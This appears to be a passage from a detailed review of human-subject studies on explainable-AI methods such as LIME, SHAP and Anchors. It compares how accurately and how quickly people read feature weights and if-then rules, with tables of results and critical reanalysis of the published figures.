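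The trust scores are not much use for comparing feature weights with if-then rules. Anchors scored 3.7 points higher than LIME, but SHAP's waterfall plot scored 6.2 points higher than its force plot, even though both plots show the same numbers. The loan decision mattered far more, as people's trust in the model was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they expected it to approve them or agreed that it should turn them down.

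The perceived-bias scores also need to be interpreted with caution. Some participants thought even the fairer model discriminated because sex and age were among its features. An explanation that mentions sex may alarm people however the model uses it, and an anchor that omits sex because other conditions are enough to guarantee the prediction may wrongly reassure them.

### Inputs near the decision boundary

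Both 2025 studies asked people about the cases that the explanations described. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) asked people to apply what they had learned to a new case. It tested 46 people with a technical background, 24 with LIME and 22 with SHAP, on a model that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. In a trial, the researchers had found that people relied on what they already believed about features such as crime rates, so they renamed the features F1 to F5. Delaunay's study did not take this precaution, so participants' existing beliefs about obesity could have influenced their answers.

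Participants studied explanations of why the model had classed three homes as low-price. They then answered four questions about each of two new homes, the first far from the decision boundary and the second close to it. For example, they had to say which two features mattered most and how the value of feature F1 affected the probability of "low-price". They earned two points for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and got zero for "I do not know".

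SHAP's average score fell significantly, from 8.18 on the first home to 5.55 on the second. LIME's average did not change significantly (5.42 and 6.0). SHAP therefore did better than LIME on the first home, which was far from the boundary, and about as well on the second, which was near it. SHAP's average total for both homes was higher, at 13.73 to LIME's 11.42, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.12).

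These results do not show that LIME works well for borderline cases. LIME users started from a low score, partly because many answered "I do not know" to a question about F3. Everyone also saw the borderline home second, and participants said they were getting used to the charts by then, so practice may have hidden a drop in scores. There was only one home of each kind, so any difference between the two would look like an effect of being near the decision boundary.

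LIME's value ranges also confused participants, who couldn't see why two homes in the same class had different ranges. For one low-price home, the explanation gave F1 as between 0.26 and 0.36, and for another as below 0.26. Jalali and colleagues attributed this to interactions between features and suggested showing how the features correlate. With LIME's default settings, a simpler reason is that the ranges are bins and the two homes fell into different ones. LIME would produce the same bin edges for any model trained on the same data, although the ranges look like rules the model follows.

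Participants in the study also made predictions about homes that the model had misclassified. They answered first after seeing one explained home from each price class, and then again after seeing explanations of misclassified homes and of homes on the other side of the boundary. The number who correctly identified both the true class and the model's wrong prediction rose from 4 to 15 with LIME and from 7 to 12 with SHAP. Some of this improvement must come from practice, since the questions were the same both times and no group repeated them without the new explanations. Still, the result fits the idea that people learn more about a boundary from a few explained mistakes than from several clear-cut successes.

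### Feeling that one understands

In Delaunay's study, people's sense of understanding did not correlate with their precision or recall, whether measured by the rating they gave while looking at each explanation or by the questionnaire at the end.

Groups that felt they understood the explanation better sometimes also read it more accurately. In the obesity task, the top quarter of people shown rules rated their understanding at about 4.7 or higher out of 5, compared with 4.2 or higher for the top quarter of those shown weights or counterfactuals. Rules also had the best precision. But in this study, an individual's confidence about the explanation did not predict whether they had read it correctly.

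A quarter of the people who saw no explanation still rated their understanding at about 4 or more. When asked what was good and bad about the explanation, some didn't seem to notice that there hadn't been one. A good part of the rating therefore has nothing to do with the explanation.

Kaufman and colleagues did find a correlation of 0.33 between perceived and actual comprehension. It is statistically reliable, but one accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other. Their six displays differed a lot in how much they showed, which may have made it easier for people to notice when they didn't understand.

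Jalali and colleagues found that people who felt confident tended to score well with SHAP but not with LIME. With LIME, the median comprehension score was 10 for people with high confidence, 14 for average confidence and 11 for low confidence. Groups of six to ten people are too small to settle much. Fifteen of the 20 people they asked found the first home harder than the second, yet none of these 15 answered the questions about the second correctly.

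Hase and Bansal found in 2020 that people's ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether it would help people predict a model's output. The later studies found that ratings also don't predict how well people read the explanation itself, which is a much easier task. A designer who asks users whether weights or rules are clearer is therefore measuring which they prefer, not how well they understand them.

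### Reading what isn't there

People also answer questions that an explanation doesn't give them enough information to answer. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 200 crowd workers and models that predict the risk of a disease. The models were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are simple enough that the researchers could guarantee that every explanation was true, so any mistake was the reader's.

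The study used four kinds of explanation: a chart of how important each feature is overall, a map of how the prediction changes with two features, a counterfactual, and the model itself. For each, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them true or false.

On the statements that the explanation settled, people were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. On the statements it left open, the best result was only 39%, with counterfactuals. Results were significantly lower with the map and the importance chart, which had produced the best results on the settled statements. Participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight on average, although it was the right answer four times.

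The bars in the importance chart had no sign, so they didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. Many people still accepted or rejected the claim that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise it. Those who got this kind of question wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

LIME's weights have signs, but people can misread them. A credit applicant, for example, may take a negative weight as a reason to raise the feature's value. For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine laypeople about weights from SHAP. All nine could say which features mattered most and whether each had helped or hurt, but four made this mistake. One reasoned that the features with negative weights must have low values and so needed to increase. That is true of many features, which makes the mistake hard to unlearn.

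The same interviews suggest that adding a second explanation doesn't solve the problem. When participants saw weights, a counterfactual and graphs of each feature's effect together, they tended to pick a favourite and use it for every question. If another explanation seemed consistent with it, they took this as proof that they had read the first one correctly. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question didn't reliably help either. The researchers then built a version that told people why the explanation in front of them couldn't answer their question before offering another. In a test with 316 people, this version significantly improved their ability to recognise what an explanation doesn't cover.

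People can also mistake a local explanation for a description of the whole model. One of Delaunay's participants, who saw weights as a graphic, liked the explanation but couldn't understand why the AI "kept selecting different criteria to assess each individual". The criteria in local explanations are supposed to vary between individuals.

### Turning a rule around

Someone who reads the rule "if the income is high and the debt is low, the model approves the loan" may wrongly conclude that the model rejects everyone else. Logicians call this error denying the antecedent. In everyday speech, the same inference is often a fair guess. For example, a parent who says "if you tidy your room, you can go out" usually means that the child can't go out otherwise.

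An anchor, however, guarantees nothing about cases outside it. If a reader reverses the rule and assumes those cases get a different prediction, how often the reader is wrong depends on how common the anchor's prediction is. Suppose a bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and an anchor for approval covers 80 of the 1,000 with a precision of 96%. The model approves about 77 of those 80 and about 523 of the other 920, so a reader who expects it to reject everyone outside the rule will be wrong about 57% of those 920. If the model approved only 100 of the 1,000 applicants, it would approve about 23 of the other 920, and the reader would be wrong about 2.5% of them.

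No experiment seems to have counted how often people who read anchors make this error. The nearest evidence is the result for counterfactuals in the 2023 survey by Xuan and colleagues. One counterfactual was, in effect, that a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 29 would have changed the prediction to low risk. Participants judged statements such as whether changing the body mass index alone would have been enough. Only 53% of answers were right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. Laypeople clearly find conditional statements hard. But participants were also told that the counterfactual was the smallest change that would work, so concluding that a smaller one would fail was correct, whereas drawing the matching conclusion from an anchor would be the error.

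In the 2018 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, students who had seen one anchor answered "I don't know" more than half the time. A student who reversed the rule would have predicted "yes" whenever it applied and "no" whenever it didn't. The result is therefore indirect evidence that the students weren't reversing the rule in every case, at least not with much confidence.

The students may sometimes have reversed a rule, assuming that the model predicts the opposite when the rule's conditions aren't met. Their perfect precision on the income data after one anchor doesn't rule this out. Most people in that data have low incomes, so a student who reversed a rule for high earners would usually have been right by luck. A bank customer with a printed rule has neither the students' training nor a reminder that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

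Researchers could measure the error fairly easily by showing people an anchor, describing someone who fails one of its conditions, and offering the answers "approved", "rejected" and "cannot infer". The 2023 survey used questions in this form, but none of its four explanations was an anchor.

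## How people reason with weights and with rules

Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while using weights and rules, because test scores don't show how people arrive at their answers. They then tested 340 other people and built a cognitive model, a computer simulation of memory and reasoning, to account for the results. The explanations in their study, *Rules or Weights?*, were global, meaning that a single decision tree or set of weights described an AI's behaviour on all inputs.

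This limits what we can conclude from the study about LIME and Anchors. Following one branch of a tree is much like checking an anchor's conditions, but a tree has a branch for every input, so its readers never need to answer "I don't know". The global weights differ from LIME's too, because readers must multiply each one by the feature's value, while LIME gives the feature's contribution directly. Readers can also memorise one set of global weights and reuse it, whereas LIME's weights change from input to input. The findings about reading an explanation therefore apply better to LIME and Anchors than the findings about remembering one.

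### What students did with each format

The AI was a small neural network that sorted either wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they are edible. The classes were named "Type 1" and "Type 2" to make it harder for students to rely on what they already knew. To use the weights, a student multiplied each one by the value of its feature and added the results, and a positive total meant Type 2.

Some students estimated this sum by multiplying only the features with the largest effects and judging whether the total was above or below zero. When it was close to zero, one student found the exact maths "too complicated for me". Others did no arithmetic. They remembered which factors were positive and which were negative, and looked at a bar showing whether each value was high or low. One reasoned that low vinegar taint, low pH and high alcohol together meant Type 2. They also learned from feedback.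 For example, one student decided that sulphates must matter more than expected.

With rules, students followed the branches of a decision tree. They reached Type 2 for one wine because its alcohol was 13%, above the first threshold of 11, its vinegar taint was below 0.56, and its sulphates were above 0.5. When the tree was hidden, students tried to recall it one question at a time, and a single mistake could put them on the wrong branch. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. Memory for weights varied. One student was confident of remembering every weight, while another remembered only that the weight for bruises on a mushroom was −500.

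For counterfactual simulation, students had to reverse the AI's prediction by changing one feature as little as possible. Some students who saw weights calculated the change they needed from the total. For example, if the total is 290 and the factor for height is 90, reducing the height by a little over 3 makes the total negative, which reverses the prediction. Others chose a feature they thought was influential and changed its value until a different prediction seemed likely.

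With rules, students moved a value across a threshold, either in the first question of the tree or in the last one on the branch. Lowering the sulphates of the wine above below 0.5 changes the tree's prediction to Type 1. The first threshold is easier to remember, but crossing it is less certain to work, because the wine moves to another branch that may also end in Type 2. With either format, some students repeated a change they had made earlier, whether or not it suited the new case.

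The think-aloud sessions can't show how well these strategies work. The experimenters partly guided the students, so Bin Rawshan and colleagues don't report the students' scores.

### Reading against remembering

In the main experiment, 340 crowd workers each saw rules, weights or a random mix of the two, for either wines or mushrooms. They made 40 forward predictions, some with the explanation visible and some from memory, and learned the AI's answer each time. Then they made 40 counterfactual changes without feedback.

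Another 300 people, nearly half of those who tried, failed the screening questions, which tested whether they understood the display and the explanations. The results therefore apply only to people who can read a simple tree or table of weights after a short tutorial, which many people apparently can't do.

People who used rules predicted the AI correctly 78.7% of the time on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine when they could see the tree, and 63.9% of the time on both from memory. People who used weights did not do significantly worse from memory. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that rules are harder to recall than to read, and that people absorb weights more easily.

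The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is stronger on wine than on mushrooms. On wine, people who used weights from memory were right 72.3% of the time, clearly better than the 63.9% for rules. On mushrooms, they were right only 65.6% of the time even with the weights in front of them, against 78.7% for rules. One possible reason they showed no drop when working from memory is that the weights had hardly helped in the first place. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also report only differences with a p-value below 0.005, so they could have left out a modest drop.

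Both kinds of explanation agreed with the AI on 90% of the test cases, so someone who followed either one perfectly would have scored 90%. Someone who guessed would have scored about 50%. On the mushroom task, people who could see a tree scored about seven tenths of the way from 50% to 90%, and people who could see weights scored about four tenths of the way.

The study had no control group without explanations, and people could learn patterns from the feedback alone, so it's unclear how much of the 63.9% came from remembering the tree. Increasing the number of weights from three to six, or the depth of the tree from two levels to three, made no significant difference.

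### A simulation of the readers

Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred how the 340 people reached their answers rather than asking them. They used the cognitive model, which combines memory, the weighing of evidence and a choice of strategy.

The simulated memory stores an explanation as separate facts. A fact is easier to recall if the person has used it often and recently, and recall fails if the fact's strength in memory falls below a threshold. Each weight is one fact, while each question in a tree involves several: which feature to check, what value to compare it with and where the answer leads. Recalling a path with three questions and a final label therefore takes about ten successful retrievals. If each retrieval works 95% of the time, the whole path comes back correctly about 60% of the time. With weights, someone who forgets one of six can still add up the other five.

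The second part of the cognitive model treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence, which psychologists call drift diffusion. For weights, the strength of the evidence is

e = |Σ wᵢxᵢ| / Σ |wᵢxᵢ|

where wᵢ is a feature's factor and xᵢ its value. If three features contribute +6, −4 and +1, the strength is 3/11, or 0.27. If all three push the same way, it is 1. The probability of choosing the answer that the sum favours is

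P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ae/ν²))

where a is the person's effort and ν is the noise in their thinking. If a/ν² is 2, this probability is 75% for the mixed case and 98% for the clear one. With a tree, the evidence is stronger when the values lie further from the thresholds on the path.

Each strategy has a value V = U − γT, where U is its chance of giving the right answer, T is the time it takes, and γ is how much the person minds spending time. A program that learns by trial and error chooses the strategy and the number of features to consider. It was trained beforehand on four other data sets.

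Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted three settings to each participant: the recall threshold, the noise and the penalty for time. The simulated participants' average forward accuracy then matched that of the real participants across 12 conditions, with a correlation of 0.91 and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points.

The cognitive model matches individual answers much less closely. The published likelihoods imply that it gave people's answers an average probability of about 58% to 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That was still better than most of the simpler simulations the researchers tried. But they fitted the settings to the same answers they used to judge the fit, so these figures don't show how well the model would predict new people's answers.

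The next table gives the simulated accuracy of each strategy in forward simulation.

| Simulated strategy | Mushrooms, visible | Mushrooms, from memory | Wine, visible | Wine, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the branches | 74.6% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 65.5% |
| Rough sum | 64.6% | 60.9% | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| Sign and size | 49.4% | 56.1% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

In the simulation, rough sums work better on mushrooms, and going by sign and size works far better on wine. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say this is because the numbers for mushrooms are smaller and easier to multiply, but the factor of −500 that one student recalled doesn't seem to fit that explanation. Some of the simulation's figures have standard errors of about 5 points, so a rough sum on wine may be a little better than guessing.

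When both formats were available, the simulated participants mostly followed the tree, even on the wine data, where using sign and size was slightly more accurate. They did so because following the tree is about two seconds faster in the cognitive model. This is a hypothesis about why people might choose rules. The experiment with real people measured their accuracy in each condition, and the think-aloud sessions showed that some people use these strategies. The estimates of how often the 340 people used each strategy, and how well it worked for them, come from the cognitive model.

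### Why rules did badly at changing the outcome

In counterfactual simulation on the wine dataset, people shown feature weights reversed the AI's prediction 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for people shown rules. There was no significant difference on the mushroom dataset. The wine result is surprising at first, because a decision tree shows exactly which thresholds matter.

But a change counted as a success only if it reversed the AI's prediction, not just the tree's. The simulation shows how much the two can differ. The figures are for trials with the explanation visible.

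| Simulated strategy | Mushrooms: reverses explanation | Mushrooms: reverses AI | Wine: reverses explanation | Wine: reverses AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working the sum backwards | 69.5% | 48.9% | 57.0% | 47.3% |
| Moving an influential feature | 71.4% | 44.9% | 55.8% | 50.3% |
| Crossing a threshold | 69.4% | 49.0% | 61.3% | 33.2% |
| Repeating an earlier change | 43.0% | 32.7% | 31.4% | 20.9% |

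On wine, crossing a threshold reverses the tree's prediction 61% of the time but the AI's only 33% of the time, so the tree's thresholds were evidently a poor guide to where the AI's prediction changes. The tree and the AI agreed on 90% of the original cases, but that agreement didn't hold for altered ones. People were told to make the smallest change that would work, so a reader who trusted the tree would stop just past the threshold, and people with rules did make smaller changes. Much of their low score may come from an unfaithful explanation rather than from poor understanding of it.

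In the cognitive model, about 43% of the changes made with rules also come from repeating an earlier change. This part of the simulation is less reliable, with a correlation of 0.72 with people's average accuracy and a typical error of 5.5 points.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that the cognitive model is better than a simple baseline at predicting which feature people will change. The baseline assumes that people pick features according to their overall importance to the AI. The comparison uses BIC, a score that should include a penalty for every fitted setting. The published values for the cognitive model leave out this penalty, although those for forward simulation include it. Adding it for the model's three settings would put the baseline ahead in four of the six groups.

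### Weights that change with each input

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, is closer to LIME because it gave people separate weights for each input, calculated with LIME or SHAP. Coloured bars showed how strongly each of five features pushed towards one class or the other.

In think-aloud sessions with 20 students, everyone who saw these signed bars roughly added them up. Some looked mainly at the longest bars, and one counted the bars on each side. In other sessions, the chart left out the opposing bars, and students reasoned in several ways. Some ignored the features' values and looked only for patterns in the bars, for example predicting Type 1 whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol. A few became confused and stopped using the explanation.

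The main experiment had 335 participants, after a screening test excluded another 165. Unlike *Rules or Weights?*, it included a group that never saw explanations. Participants who could see signed weights predicted the AI's output significantly better than that group. Those who had practised with weights also did better when they could no longer see them, though the details varied between the three data sets.

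However, according to a cognitive model fitted to these answers, only 32% to 65% of participants still tried to add up contributions when they could no longer see the signed bars. The rest relied instead on a few features that seemed to matter in general. Local weights therefore seem harder to remember than a single global set, as one would expect, because they change every time.

The results with visible bars are weaker evidence of understanding, because an explanation of the tested input can reveal the answer. The study didn't include rules, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues leave a cognitive model of how people read anchors to future work.

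### Trees against regressions

An older and larger experiment favoured trees. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people and analysed answers from the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. Participants had to work out a model's output by hand, then say what it would be after a small change to one input. They did this for a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, each trained on different artificial data.

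| | Original input | Changed input | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on either question. The tree's lead over the regression is far too large to be chance, but it partly reflects how people had to do the task. They followed the tree as a flow chart, but for the regression they filled in a worksheet with blanks for each multiplication, then a total, then 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)). The last step was unnecessary, because the result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero. People in the 2026 studies used rough sums, while people using the worksheet worked through exact ones, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

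Slack and colleagues found that people's accuracy with decision trees fell as the path through the tree got longer. Accuracy with the regression showed no clear trend, but they tested it over a smaller range of sizes.

Other comparisons have been less clear-cut. In the 2023 survey by Xuan and colleagues, overall comprehension didn't differ significantly between the logistic regression and the decision tree, although the regression group was somewhat better at recognising what the explanations left open. Most of those explanations were charts or counterfactuals, so the survey provides little evidence about how well people read the tree or the formula itself. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared linear regressions and decision trees with black-box models on public policy problems. According to Xuan and colleagues' summary, people could find the black-box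 models just as explainable, possibly because the simple models gave them too much information at once.

The layout of rules also affects how well people understand them. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* reports a 2011 experiment in which people did better with decision tables than with trees or lists of rules, although all three can express the same logic. A result for trees may therefore not hold for anchors, even when both use the same conditions.

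### Does the shape of the data explain the mixed results?

Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that weights suit data in which each feature has a steady, roughly linear effect, such as the wine data, and that rules suit less linear data, such as the mushroom data. They add that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller, with two fewer end points.

The 2019 experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that linear data favour weights, because its data were about as linear as possible and the regression still did not do better than the trees. Every model classified its test data perfectly, which a logistic regression can do only if a straight line or flat plane separates the classes. Three of the four data sets were also rotated, which probably forced the trees to approximate a slanting boundary with many small steps.

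In forward simulation on the mushroom data, the weights were as good a guide as the tree, since both agreed with the AI on 90% of the test cases. Less linear data could still have made the sums harder to judge or the feedback harder to learn from. But the wine and mushroom tasks also differed in the size of the numbers and in the tree, so two data sets can't show which difference mattered.

The forward results fit better with whether people could see the explanation. People did better with trees in 2019 and on mushrooms, when the trees were visible, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues report no significant difference between visible rules and visible weights on wine. When people worked from memory on wine, they did better with weights. In the 2020 experiment, students predicted without looking back at the explanations, and only LIME gave a clear gain on incomes. That is at least compatible with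 this pattern, though the explanations were local. A proper test would use artificial data like Slack and colleagues', vary only how linear the boundary is, and hide the explanation in half the trials.

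## How long people take with weights and with rules

A rule seems quicker to use than a list of weights because it needs no arithmetic, and students in the 2018 experiment were faster with anchors. Studies may time how long people take to read an explanation, to apply it to a new input, or to finish the whole task, including steps like watching a video or filling in a form. Most report one figure that combines at least two of these. As a result, a format that saves ten seconds of reading can look much faster in one study and no faster in another, where reading is a small part of a four-minute task.

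### Seconds per prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues reported the average number of seconds that students took per prediction, before seeing any explanation and after each round of explanations.

| Task | No explanation | LIME, first round | Anchors, first round | LIME, second round | Anchors, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 29.8 ± 14 | 28.5 ± 10 | 13.0 ± 4 | 37.8 ± 20 | 10.5 ± 3 |
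| Prisoners | 35.7 ± 26 | 24.6 ± 6 | 14.4 ± 5 | 24.4 ± 7 | 19.2 ± 10 |
| First photograph | 18.7 ± 20 | 8.6 ± 3 | 5.4 ± 2 | – | – |
| Second photograph | 13.9 ± 20 | 11.1 ± 8 | 3.7 ± 1 | – | – |

Students were faster with anchors in all six comparisons. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the measured time as the time to "understand and use" an explanation, so it includes both reading the explanation and applying it.

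The Anchors paper does not define its ± figures. If they are standard deviations across about 13 students per group, five of the six gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 24.4 and 19.2 seconds could easily be.

Students always did the round without explanations first, so they probably sped up afterwards partly through practice. The table therefore can't show that explanations save time compared with having none. Practice is less of a problem for comparing LIME with anchors, because both groups had the same amount.

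On the income data, people took about nine seconds longer per prediction when given a second LIME explanation, but two and a half seconds less when given a second anchor. A reader with two lists of weights may have to work out two sums and then reconcile them, whereas someone with two rules can stop as soon as one applies.

### How quickly people can answer "I don't know"

Students with anchors answered "I don't know" far more often than students with LIME, as their lower perceived coverage shows. Seeing that a rule doesn't apply may be quick, since one failed condition is enough. Some of the time saved with anchors could therefore come from skipping questions rather than answering them faster.

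Ribeiro and colleagues don't report separate times for students' predictions and their "I don't know" answers. If the average times include both, dividing them by perceived coverage gives the time spent per prediction. Dividing again by human precision gives the time spent per correct prediction.

| Task | Seconds per prediction ventured: LIME | Anchors | Seconds per right prediction: LIME | Anchors |
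|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, one explanation | 32 | 30 | 47 | 30 |
| Incomes, two explanations | 48 | 17 | 54 | 19 |
| Prisoners, one explanation | 44 | 59 | 45 | 60 |
| Prisoners, two explanations | 39 | 42 | 53 | 44 |
| First photograph | 12 | 17 | 21 | 18 |
| Second photograph | 20 | 14 | 27 | 14 |

By the first measure, anchors no longer lead in three of the six comparisons. On the prisoner data, abstention alone could explain the difference in time. If "I don't know" took 6 seconds and a prediction took 39 with either method, the averages after one explanation would be 24.3 seconds with LIME and 14.1 with anchors, both within half a second of the published figures. The averages after two explanations fit similar times, 6 seconds for "I don't know" and 35 for a prediction.

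Abstention can't explain why students were faster with anchors than with LIME on the income questions after two explanations. Students with anchors made a prediction on 62% of those questions. Even if answering "I don't know" took them no time, their predictions would have averaged 17 seconds each, less than half the overall average of 37.8 seconds with LIME.

"I don't know" is also probably not always a quick answer. Before seeing explanations, students gave it to 60% of the questions about the first photograph and 69% about the second, yet they took longer per question than they did later with either method. Some of the extra time must be due to unfamiliarity with the task, but people with no rule to check may also think for a while before giving up.

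The last two columns matter most to someone who mainly wants correct answers, and anchors do better in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the prisoner data after one explanation, where the anchor applied to so few people that students spent a minute per correct prediction.

### When the explanation is a small part of the task

Delaunay found little or no difference in how long people took with different kinds of explanation. He tested for a difference with an F value, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Chance alone would produce a value near 1. The kind of explanation had an F value of 2.49 in the reoffending task, which is weak evidence of an effect (p < 0.1), and 0.78 in the obesity task, which is no evidence of one. Whether people saw text or graphics made no significant difference either.

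His participants ticked features on a list, whereas the students in the 2018 study applied the explanation to a new person. Going through the list takes time whatever the explanation looks like, so a few seconds saved by reading a rule would be hard to detect. It is also unclear what he timed, because his text describes the time people needed to indicate the important features, but the caption of his results table describes the time to complete the whole round of tasks.

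In the obesity task, age had a much clearer effect on how long people took than the explanation did (F = 8.97, p < 0.01). Delaunay reports that older people took longer but found more of the listed features, and he suggests that younger people answered more impulsively. His analysis doesn't support the claim that older people found more of the features, because age was related to precision in that task but had an F value of only 0.02 for recall.

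Even larger differences can be missed when a study times the whole task. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), the time for each scenario included reading a status report, watching a video, looking at images, putting together an answer and writing a short justification. People with explanations averaged 3.55 minutes and people without them averaged 3.68, which was not a significant difference. The paper concludes that the explanations added no processing time. But the standard deviations were 2.57 and 3.09 minutes, so an extra 15 seconds of reading could go unnoticed unless the groups were very large.

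### Simulated seconds

The cognitive model built by Bin Rawshan and colleagues takes 9.1 seconds to predict a wine's type by following a decision tree, and 11.1 seconds to do it from the signs and sizes of the weights. These figures are not measurements of people. The researchers assumed that reading an item takes one second and that each mental calculation takes two, based on earlier research on reading and arithmetic. They then added the time that the simulated reader needs to make up its mind:

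T = (a / e) × tanh(ae / ν²)

The simulated reader takes longer to decide when the weights conflict. In the earlier example, with contributions of +6, −4 and +1, deciding takes nearly twice as long as when all three contributions have the same sign. Real readers plausibly slow down in the same way.

The simulated reader is fastest when it follows the tree, on both data sets and whether or not the explanation is visible. This takes 8.3 to 9.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.4 to 12.3 for the two ways of using weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say they needed only rough differences, not a precise match to people's response times, so that the simulated reader could weigh accuracy against time when choosing a strategy. The real participants took 51 minutes on average for a session with a tutorial, 80 trials and some questions about themselves. That is 38 seconds per trial with everything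 included, which is too rough a measure to confirm or refute a difference of two seconds.

### What a longer rule costs

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how response time grows with the size and complexity of a set of rules. They recruited 900 crowd workers and analysed answers from 367, mainly excluding people who had failed the practice questions. The rules described what imaginary aliens like to eat, or which medicines they need, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Response time was measured from when a question appeared until the person submitted an answer. The rules stayed on the screen throughout, so this includes time spent both reading the rules and applying them. Only response times for correct answers were counted.

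The table gives the average number of seconds that each change added.

| Change | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line in the set of rules | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more option in the "then" part of each line | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Giving the concepts names and defining them separately, instead of writing them out in the rules | 13.0 | 7.9 |
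| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Asking how a change to the input affects the answer, instead of asking for a prediction | 21.0 | 13.7 |

The last row comes from the experiment on length. The effect of repetition could be chance. So could the effect of length in the recipe version, after allowing for the number of tests, while in the medicine version it is clear. (Lage and colleagues' text has the two versions the other way round, but their p-values point to the medicines.)

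Surprisingly, naming concepts slowed people down, even though breaking a long rule into named parts is a common way to make it clearer. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. People had to find the definition, work out whether it held, and then go back to the rule.

None of these changes to the rules had a clear effect on accuracy. People seem to have dealt with harder rules by taking longer, in line with their instructions to put accuracy first and speed second. Someone in a hurry might make more mistakes instead. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of this research, also found that longer explanations affected time much more than accuracy. Extra lines slowed people down the most in the 2018 version, but new concepts did in the 2019 version.

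These results apply best to someone using several anchors at once. If ten anchors behave like a ten-line set of rules, each answer would take eight or nine seconds longer than with two anchors. The results apply less well to one long anchor, because Lage and colleagues didn't vary the number of conditions in the "if" part of a rule. They thought people could scan that part quickly. That may not be true of an anchor with nine conditions, since a reader has to check them all before applying it.

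According to Lage and colleagues, Lakkaraju and colleagues found in 2016 that people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately with separate rules than with an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if the earlier ones do not. Anchors are separate rules, so they should have this advantage.

No equivalent measurement seems to exist for lists of weights, so it's unknown how many seconds a sixth or tenth weight adds.

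The same changes that slowed people down also made them rate the rules as harder to use. This suggests that most of the students in 2018 may have preferred anchors partly because they could use them faster. Lage and colleagues warn that the link between speed and ratings may partly reflect pay, because crowd workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

### Whether faster means better understood

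The 2018 students were usually faster and more precise with anchors, but among people using the same format, the slower ones sometimes do better. In the study by Jalali and colleagues, people who spent longer on LIME's explanations scored higher. Those with more expertise and confidence often answered quickly and scored lower, perhaps because they assumed they already knew how to read the charts. The study gives no figures for this pattern, and only 24 people used LIME, so it is suggestive at best.

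A larger study found a similar but weak relationship between time and accuracy. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people explanations of programs trained to play the video game Ms. Pacman. Each program had one of four goals, such as eating dots or staying alive, and people had to identify it. Those who spent more time overall tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.325). With 100 people, a correlation of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but time accounts for only about 11% of the variation in accuracy.

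Towers and colleagues also compared the times for right and wrong answers with each of four kinds of explanation. The times differed significantly for only one, a sentence describing the program's next move, where right answers took longer (p = 0.029). Four independent tests would produce at least one significant result by luck nearly one time in five. People given this sentence also had to imagine how a single move might serve each goal, so the extra time may have gone into reasoning rather than reading.

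No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have timed people using LIME and Anchors side by side. The closest is *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), whose result goes against the idea that rules are quick. Thirty people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a picture with the important regions highlighted, or a decision tree with the relevant path marked. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and people could recognise them because their explanations mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather.

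People took significantly longer to decide with trees than with sentences or pictures (p < 0.001), but they were less likely to make several mistakes in a row with trees. Silva and colleagues think the tree made it easier to see why the previous decision had been wrong. The only significant difference in how often people accepted wrong advice was between sentences and pictures.

The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and a highlighted picture is much easier to take in than a list of signed numbers. A tree also shows branches that don't apply to the case, so it gives people more to read than an anchor does. That extra material may have slowed people down, and it may also have helped them correct themselves.
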